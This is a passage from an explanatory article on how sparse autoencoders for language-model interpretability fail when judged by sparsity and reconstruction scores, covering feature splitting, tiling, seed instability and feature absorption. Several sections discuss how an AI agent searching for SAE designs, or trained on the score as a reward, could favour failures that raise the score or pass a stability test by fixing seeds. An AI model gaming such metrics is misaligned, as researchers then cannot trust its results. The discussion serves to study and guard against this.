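# How sparse autoencoders fail when they are optimized for sparsity and reconstruction

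## Sparse autoencoders and the score they are judged by

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person could recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2023 and 2024, SAEs became a standard tool of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers mostly compare SAEs on how accurately they rebuild the original activity and how few dictionary entries they use per input. Neither quantity measures whether the entries match anything in the network. An SAE can improve on both while its dictionary becomes less faithful or harder to read, and researchers have found several ways this happens.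 The problem is more pressing now that some researchers use AI agents to design SAEs, because the agents can try many designs overnight to improve whatever score they are given.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of a single neuron. To find out what a neuron does, we can collect the texts on which its output is high and look for what they share. Often these texts seem to share nothing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

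*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out both parts of the usual explanation. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents each feature (each concept the network itself keeps track of) as a direction in the space of activation vectors. An activation vector is then a sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The second, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$.

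*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart. If only green is present, at strength 1, the reading along the red direction is −0.5, and a network that sets negative values to zero correctly outputs no red. If red and green are both present at strength 1, the red reading is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it should be. Overlap between directions, called interference, therefore causes errors when features occur together, which seldom happens if each feature is rarely present. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained toy networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, and at 90 percent it stored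 all five, arranged as a pentagon. They thought it very unclear how far such results apply to real networks.

Researchers still dispute how unreadable neurons are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread its classic examples, and estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of a related model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse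 in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) takes the opposing side. It tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

If the optimists are right, SAEs may be unnecessary for layers made of neurons. But many SAEs, including the largest ones discussed below, work on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Its coordinates have no special status, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so it has no neurons to interpret. New SAE variants were still appearing in mid-2026, for instance in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

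### How an SAE works

If both hypotheses hold, every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, and the task is to recover that set. This is an old mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is an approximate way to solve it that takes little compute.

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers, and let the SAE have $n$ hidden units, or latents, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. The first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each latent fires:

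$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity that turns most of the values into zeros. The simplest choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The second half, the decoder, adds up one direction per active latent:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activation vectors:

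$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reached 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4. Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that training has succeeded, but a latent may not match a feature.

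Without a sparsity requirement, an SAE can reconstruct $x$ perfectly while revealing nothing new about it. A ReLU SAE with $2d$ latents can do this by using two latents for each coordinate of $x$, one that passes on the coordinate when it is positive and one when it is negative. The dictionary is then just the original coordinates. About $d$ latents fire on every input, so requiring that at most a few dozen fire rules this solution out.

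SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce that demand:

- An L1 SAE adds the sum of all latent activations to the loss, so that any firing costs something.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, $k$ per input on average, so one input can use more latents than another.
- A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any activation below a threshold that it learns for each latent, under a sparsity penalty whose coefficient the designer tunes.

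The L1 penalty is only a proxy for the number of active latents, and Gao and colleagues note that it also shrinks every activation toward zero. The penalty can also fall without any change in which latents are active. Halving a latent's activations and doubling the length of its decoder direction halves its penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent will find this rescaling because it lowers the loss. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) removed the benefit of rescaling by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

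### L0, explained variance and the frontier

L0 is the average number of latents that fire per input. Write $p_i$ for the firing frequency of latent $i$, the share of inputs on which it is active. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \mathbf{1}(f_i > 0)\Big] = \sum_i \Pr(f_i > 0) = \sum_i p_i$$

An SAE's L0 is the sum of its latents' firing frequencies, whatever the latents mean. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, each latent fires on about 0.3 percent of inputs on average. A latent that fires on half of all inputs adds 0.5 to L0, as much as a thousand latents that each fire on one input in two thousand. Several of the failures amount to different ways of dividing a given L0 among the latents.

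Explained variance measures the reconstruction:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always outputting the average activation vector. Gao and colleagues report the fraction on the right, called normalized mean squared error, which gives the same information. The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production language model, each had an L0 below 300 and an explained variance of at least 0.65.

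Loss recovered measures reconstruction by its effect on the language model. The researcher swaps the real activations for the SAE's reconstructions during a run and records how well the model then predicts the next token. Let $H_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss after the swap, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activations altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

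Zeroing the residual stream wrecks a model, so $H_0$ is enormous and almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. If the loss were 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the SAE and 12.0 with zeros, loss recovered would be 98 percent. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2 percent, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that inserting a leading SAE of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of its compute, and that reporting losses on a linear scale hid this. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, prediction loss and squared error move together in a regular way as SAEs grow, so the choice between the two measures may matter less for ranking similar SAEs than one would expect from these numbers.

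Reconstruction is easier with more active latents, so explained variance and L0 mean little separately. Suppose SAE designs A and B each have 16,384 latents. At an L0 of 50, A explains 0.76 of the variance and B explains 0.80, so B is better at that sparsity. If A reaches 0.82 when retrained at an L0 of 100, that doesn't show it is better than B, because it is using twice as many active latents. To compare the designs properly, one trains each at several levels of sparsity and plots explained variance against L0. The upper edge of all the points is the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, and a new design counts as progress if its curve runs above the old one. A frontier score is any single number that summarizes this comparison, such as the explained variance at an L0 of 50, or the L0 needed to explain 0.80 of the variance, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

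SAEs should also be compared at equal width. Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare errors across different numbers of latents, since a wider dictionary achieves a low error more easily. At the extreme, where there are as many latents as data points, the frontier becomes meaningless. For example, an SAE could have one latent for each vector in a finite set of distinct activation vectors, all scaled to length one. Each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction both equal its vector, and the SAE keeps only the largest latent on each input. The matching latent is always the largest, because its dot product with the input is one and every other is smaller. Explained variance is then perfect at an L0 of 1, but the dictionary is just a list of the data. Gao and colleagues describe the infinitely wide version of this SAE as "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

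### Why the field uses this score anyway

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check latents against, so researchers need a proxy. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory measure but did not find one. They tried the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together, but this could favour SAEs with hundreds of active latents and did not generally match their judgement of which latents made sense. They instead used a mix of manual inspection, firing frequencies, reconstruction error and toy models. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as their guide. In their experience, SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, provided the L1 coefficient was reasonable, though they had little confidence that the measure was optimal.

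The score also has a theoretical justification. Recovering thousands of feature strengths from a much shorter activation vector is impossible in general, and becomes possible only when few of the strengths are non-zero. So if features are sparse directions, a dictionary that reconstructs well with few active entries meets a condition that the true dictionary would also meet. But as the list of data shows, other dictionaries can meet this condition too, and some meet it better. In *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call the sparsity–reconstruction curve necessary but not sufficient, and observe that most work on new designs still reports little else of substance. Their description seems about right, but it understates the concern that optimizing the score can favor a wrong dictionary over the true one.

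### Probes, precision and recall

Some checks on SAEs don't depend on reconstruction. The simplest starts with text that a researcher has labelled for a chosen concept. A linear probe is a classifier, usually logistic regression, that predicts whether the concept is present from a learned weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. A $k$-sparse probe does the same but may use only $k$ of an SAE's latents. If a probe with $k = 1$ works well, a single latent tracks the concept. Gao and colleagues ran one-latent probes on 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as sentiment and language identification, and acknowledged that the method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

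Two numbers describe how well a latent tracks a concept. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the tokens in their data but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fires, a precision of 0.81. Its recall has gaps. In a sample of texts the latent failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and in exactly those places another latent fired instead. F1 combines the two numbers as

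$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A latent with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of only 0.18.

Written explanations of latents, which language models now produce and grade in bulk, can similarly score well while being too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on *stop*" scored well under an early grading scheme because it covered every firing, even though it also predicted many that never happened.

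For a real language model, F1 can be computed only for concepts that somebody has labelled. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead uses artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, so every latent can be compared with the true feature closest to it. The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes on the same data reached 0.974. The probes had the advantage of training on the true labels, but their score shows that a linear method could recover the information. Ranking the SAEs by F1 also gave a different order from ranking them by reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the input from nested subsets of their latents, had the highest F1 but poor explained variance. F1 was poor for the design with the highest explained variance, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's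 contribution before choosing the next. Synthetic data can't establish what happens inside a language model, but these data satisfied the linear representation hypothesis by construction, which should be the easy case for an SAE.

### Two levels of optimization

At least two processes shape an SAE. The inner one, gradient descent, adjusts the encoder and decoder weights during a single training run to lower the loss. It does not change the number of latents, the sparsity level, the form of the encoder or the loss function. The outer process changes those between runs. People have always done this. For instance, Templeton and colleagues varied the number of latents and training steps to find the best use of a computing budget, then tried several learning rates and kept the one with the lowest loss.

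An agent can now search for better SAE designs. In *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.6 ran unattended on a server. In each round it proposed a change to the SAE, wrote the code, trained the result for about 20 minutes on one GPU, and wrote a report that later rounds could build on. It aimed to improve performance on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. In a real language model they are unknown, so the most readily available target for an agent is explained variance at a fixed L0.

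The two levels of optimization matter because one can easily reach a failure that the other can't. Gradient descent can't add latents, so at an ordinary width it will never produce an SAE with a separate latent for each data point. An agent that is allowed to choose the width can move toward that SAE by adding latents, and each addition may raise its score.

In Chanin's loop, the score only helps to select among candidate SAEs and never changes the agent's weights. The damage from a bad score is therefore limited to a bad SAE, which somebody can inspect and throw away. A commenter on Chanin's post pointed out that agents try far more ideas than people do, so they are likely to mistake noise for improvement. Suppose 100 designs are equally good and the score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.005. The top scorer will on average appear about 0.0125 better than the rest by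 chance. Fresh random seeds and held-out data for the final comparison remove most of this error, but they don't correct a score that reliably favours the wrong SAEs.

In reinforcement learning the score is a reward, and training changes the agent's weights to make the actions that led up to a high score more likely. An agent trained this way on the frontier score could learn a general habit of proposing designs with the failures that raise the score, even for SAEs that nobody has checked yet. A small bias in the score that would otherwise be a nuisance is therefore more serious when the score is used as a reward.

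For each known failure, we need to know whether the frontier score rises, stays the same, or falls as the failure gets worse. We can find out by comparing two SAEs with the same L0, where one has the failure and the other has less of it or none. They should also have the same width, unless width is what causes the failure. If the score rises, optimizing for it encourages the failure, and a more capable agent should be expected to produce more of it. If the score stays the same, the failure appears or disappears by chance, and the agent has no reason to notice. If the score falls, the agent has an incentive to remove the failure, but it may do so by any means that restores the score, including introducing a different failure that the score rewards.

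## Feature splitting and the lack of one correct dictionary

Bricken and colleagues noticed that the latents in their SAEs formed clusters, which grew as they widened the dictionary. With 512 latents, one fired on text in base64, an encoding that writes binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did, and with 16,384 there were many more. They called this feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a larger SAE replace one general latent in a smaller one. Of the three base64 latents, one fired mostly on letters and one mostly on digits. The third looked arbitrary until they decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encoded ordinary text.

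### Why a wider SAE scores better

Suppose a language model represents tokens starting with lower-case "l" as $c + u$ and tokens starting with upper-case "L" as $c - u$, and both kinds are equally common. The vector $c$, of length 1, represents the letter. The vector $u$, of length 0.5 and perpendicular to $c$, represents the case. An SAE with only one latent for these tokens reconstructs them best when that latent points along $c$. The latent then fires on every L token but does not encode the case, so each reconstruction has a squared error of 0.25.

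An SAE with two latents available can point them along $c + u$ and $c - u$. Exactly one fires on each L token, and the error is zero. If L tokens make up a share $p$ of the inputs, the pair adds $p/2 + p/2 = p$ to L0, the same as the single latent did. The SAE could instead keep a latent for the letter and add one for each case. This would also remove the error, but two latents would fire on every L token, doubling the contribution to L0. The frontier score therefore favours the split, and it does not penalize the extra latent.

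In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs of different widths on GPT-2 Small. As the width increased from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, L0 stayed between 42 and 44 while the squared error fell from 1.89 to 1.14.

Splitting explains only part of this gain, because wider SAEs also learn concepts that narrower ones miss. Leask and colleagues tested for this by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. The error fell if a latent carried new information and rose if it duplicated something the smaller SAE already represented. They could mostly predict which would happen from cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents tended to lower the error if their decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 to every decoder direction in the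 smaller SAE. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 were below this threshold when compared with an SAE half the size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 percent. The other latents mostly represented information that the smaller SAE already had, and swapping them in for their counterparts almost always lowered L0.

Better training would probably not remove the incentive to split features. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) derives splitting from the sparse-reconstruction objective in a simplified linear model, without assuming any limits in the encoder, the optimizer or the data.

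### Detecting a split with probes

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a real version of the L example in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on tokens starting with upper-case "L".

They detected feature splitting with $k$-sparse probes. For the concept "starts with L", they fitted a logistic regression on all the latents with an L1 penalty, kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trained an ordinary probe on those. They then raised $k$ one at a time and counted a split whenever the additional latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. F1 jumped between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ for L but hardly changed for N. They chose the threshold by inspection, after seeing that clear splits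 raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

If both latents have perfect precision, the test misses a smaller piece that holds less than about 6 percent of the concept's cases. When the larger latent covers a share $r$ of the concept, F1 is $2r/(1+r)$ with that latent alone and 1 with both, so a jump of 0.05 to 0.1 means that the smaller piece holds roughly 10 to 18 percent of the cases. The test also undercounts fine splits. If a concept broke into fifty equally common pieces, each new latent would raise F1 by less than the one before, and the test would stop after counting eight pieces. It also needs labels, so it can't find splits in concepts that nobody thought to look for.

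Chanin and colleagues found more splits in SAEs with a lower L0. This fits the mechanism, because when fewer latents can fire on a token, an SAE gains more from a latent that carries several facts about that token.

### Granularity or composition

Chanin and colleagues don't think this kind of splitting is necessarily a problem, since both halves of the L pair are easy to identify and whether one latent or two is better depends on the task. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary represents the same features with less specific latents. On this view, a narrow SAE is a summary of a wide one, and the exact number of latents matters less than it seems to. They also have evidence that some splits follow distinctions the model uses. Their smallest SAE has a latent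 for "the" in mathematical prose, which raises the probability that words like "denominator" and "theorem" come next. One of the more specific latents that replace it fires in machine-learning text and raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier" instead.

The conjecture assumes that the most finely split latents are closest to what the network represents. But the network might represent a small number of basic attributes, and the fine latents might be combinations of them. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, of which two fire on a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for every coloured shape, so only one fires. The larger SAE has a lower L0, but its latents capture no new attributes. The number of combinations grows quickly. Three attributes with ten values each need 30 latents if the SAE keeps the attributes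 separate and 1,000 if it uses one for every combination, which cuts L0 from three to one.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller ones). The latents that improved the smaller SAEs show that those SAEs were incomplete. To test whether the latents of larger SAEs are atomic, they trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. One meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German words, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

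*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier post by six of the same researchers, explains why this is expected. Any input about Einstein is also about a physicist and a German, so the sparsest solution is for the Einstein latent to add those directions itself. In feature absorption, the general latent also does not activate on such inputs. In the post, a latent for the word "talk" became seven latents when the dictionary doubled in size. Most of them combined a shared direction for talking with another property, such as being a noun or starting a sentence.

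These decompositions are lossy. The meta-SAE explains about 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the list of parts omits much of what makes the Einstein latent specific to Einstein. The researchers don't claim to have found the true atoms, and they note that "Einstein" may be a more useful unit than "man" for some purposes. The parts did allow finer edits in an informal test on GPT-2. Editing with whole latents amounted to replacing Tokyo with Paris, whereas editing a few parts could make the model favour French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency while keeping the city in Japan.

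Whether splitting does harm seems to depend on what the dictionary is for. Someone who wants a readable detector for a concept can pick a width and combine a few latents if necessary. Leask and colleagues found no width that was best across datasets in their tests with one-latent probes. Someone who wants a list of the parts the network computes with has a bigger problem, because a wide SAE can hide a part inside hundreds of combinations. That SAE would still have a higher frontier score.

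### Tiling a continuous feature

Some features, such as a colour or a starting letter, are either present or absent, but others vary continuously. For instance, a network might place the days of the week around a circle. Researchers call such a feature a feature manifold because its values trace out a curve or surface in several dimensions.

Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly, but almost every point needs two of them to fire. If only one may fire, the SAE does best by spacing its latents evenly around the circle and using the nearest. The average squared error is then about 0.18 with 4 latents, 0.05 with 8 and 0.006 with 24. Adding latents narrows the arc each one covers and lowers the error at the same L0, even though the circle is only one feature of the network.

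Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked what such tiling does to the rest of the dictionary. They treat SAE training as an allocation problem. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, and the SAE's loss on it is $L_i(n_i)$ when it has $n_i$ latents. With $N$ latents in total, the best SAE solves

$$\min \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

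If every feature is simply on or off, one latent is enough for each, and a wider SAE just learns more features in order of frequency. Suppose instead that frequencies fall off as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature keeps shrinking as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta < \alpha$, the number of features that get any latents at all grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

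For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds about five times as many features. In a simulation where one feature was a manifold and the others were simply on or off, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of the remaining latents represented the manifold.

These exponents are plausible but uncertain. Firing frequencies in two Gemma Scope SAEs suggest an $\alpha$ of around 0.5 to 0.7, if latents correspond to features. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of 0.05 on synthetic hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. The best counterargument is that when they let the strength of the feature vary, so that the points filled a thick shell, the SAEs stopped tiling after about two latents per dimension. Real features also vary in strength. In Gemma Scope, Michaud and colleagues didn't find the large groups of nearly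 parallel decoder directions that heavy tiling would produce. They leave open whether real SAEs are affected.

Their experiments with varying input strength used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, whose latents each have a fixed threshold. A strong input in a neighbouring arc can cross that threshold, which may be why narrow arcs stop helping. A TopK SAE has no fixed threshold. It keeps the largest latents, and scaling the input need not change which ones those are, so the reassuring result may not hold for TopK SAEs.

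### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If there were one correct dictionary and SAEs found it, two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Because latents have no fixed order, they paired the two SAEs' latents one-to-one with a standard matching algorithm that maximizes total similarity. They matched the encoder weights and decoder weights separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

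About 30 percent of latents were shared between runs for SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, and about 35 percent of a typical SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent it was paired with in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run evidently misses many concepts that another run would find.

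Overlap fell with more latents or a larger $k$, and rose with longer training. It was lower between TopK SAEs than between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, whose SAEs were mostly smaller and used L1, had found that 94 percent of latents matched between SAEs of equal size.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the latents that don't reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and for each latent in one SAE they counted how many of the others contained a close match. On average a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the others, but most reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. The latents in this smaller group tended to fire on word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them barely changed the reconstruction.

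Together, the unstable latents still filled nearly the same low-dimensional region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data in which 80 features pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly on every seed, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two non-parallel directions can describe a plane, so the data may give little reason to prefer one pair over another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a similar pattern between two SAEs. A single vector from the second SAE could replace only 20 percent of the first SAE's decoder directions. Combinations of several vectors could replace another 51 percent, and the remaining 29 percent had no adequate substitute.

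Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE designs at the same width of 16,384 latents. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. HierarchicalTopK is a variant trained to reconstruct at several sparsity levels at once.

| SAE design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
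| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |

At roughly equal L0, the designs that reconstruct best are the least reproducible. Choosing among these five by explained variance would mean picking TopK or BatchTopK, which have the lowest share of stable latents. The unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction, so they look more like a side effect of designs that score well for other reasons than a cause of the better scores.

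### Reconstruction converges first

Reconstruction can stop improving long before the dictionary becomes reproducible. Liu (2026), in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but agreement between the decoders of different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Liu measures agreement by finding, for each latent, the most similar one in the other SAE and averaging those similarities. The average reached 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. Random dictionaries score about 0.30 rather than zero because some of their many directions happen to be close. Liu also checked the effect on three Pythia language models.

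*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, also from 2026, reports that with limited computing power, reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoder similarity is still within 1.5 percent of the random baseline. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do lagged behind.

Longer training may not solve the whole problem. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the unstable share settled at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The early gap still matters for automated search, because an agent that compares designs after 20 minutes of training, as Claude did in Chanin's loop, could be choosing among dictionaries that another seed would not reproduce. Once explained variance has levelled off, an agent guided by the score also has no reason to train for longer.

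### What widening pays, and what a constraint would change

An agent that is free to choose the width can improve its score by splitting features. The GPT-2 SAEs improved with every increase in width, so an agent could keep adding latents until it ran out of memory or time. Some of the gain would come from real discovery, but the score doesn't show how much came from splitting, tiling or combining attributes instead.

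When the width is fixed, each split uses a latent that could have done something else, but splitting can still be the better use of it. If L tokens make up 1 percent of the inputs, splitting the L latent in the example above reduces the average squared error by 0.0025. Using the extra latent for a new feature of length 1 that occurs on 0.1 percent of inputs reduces the error by only 0.001 and also adds to L0. A fixed width thus removes the unlimited gain but leaves an incentive to split common concepts before learning rare ones. The agent can act on this incentive by changing the encoder or the training loss.

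A stability test would address a different problem, disagreement between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction. An agent rewarded for agreement would have a reason to train longer, avoid needless width and perhaps look beyond TopK. One alternative design gives latents a fixed order, and *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports that it is more consistent than Matryoshka SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly retrained. The resulting SAEs were more stable and explained nearly as much variance as before, but the method requires training all the source SAEs first.

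But agreement between seeds is not evidence against splitting, because every run may split "starts with L" by case in the same way. Leask and colleagues' SAEs agreed on 94 percent of their latents, yet the Einstein latent comes from the same family of SAEs. A stability test would mostly catch arbitrary choices, such as where to divide a plane or a circle, and would miss combinations that the objective favours on every seed.

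An agent could also pass the test by giving two runs the same starting weights and data order, which would make them agree whatever the SAE had learned. This can happen by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's team that every Gemma Scope SAE had started from the same seed, which may have inflated another group's matches between layers. The evaluator should therefore set the seeds and compare the result with random dictionaries. Similar decoder directions may still not be enough to establish a match. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes to report how many matched pairs also pass a test of their effect on the model's output. That test would be harder to pass by copying a starting point only in the decoder.

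## Feature absorption: general latents with hidden gaps

Latent 6510 in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on the token "short", even though the language model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same activations classifies its first letter correctly. Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT" instead. Chanin and colleagues, who found this pair, named the problem feature absorption. A latent for a general concept does not fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent represents the general concept's direction in those cases.

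Feature splitting is less of a problem, since both halves of a split "starts with L" latent are still about the letter. Absorption leaves a latent for "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words", and the rest of the concept is represented by latents that seem to be about those words. You can't find the exceptions by reading the texts on which latent 6510 fires, because it doesn't fire on the exceptions.

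*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) formalizes the difference between splitting and absorption. In its model of splitting, several latents replace one latent and keep its decoder direction $d$, and each fires on its own share of the inputs. In its model of absorption, the general latent keeps its direction but fires only outside the specific cases, where a single latent with a new direction supplies both concepts. In both models the total contribution to the reconstruction is unchanged, so the squared error stays the same.

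### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss of an L1 SAE in a simple case. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for what is specific to the word "short". The directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The features form a hierarchy, meaning that $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. Every input is therefore $f_1$ alone (with probability $p_{10}$), $f_1 + f_2$ (with probability $p_{11}$), or neither.

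The SAE has two ReLU latents without biases. Their encoder directions $e_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$ depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1$$
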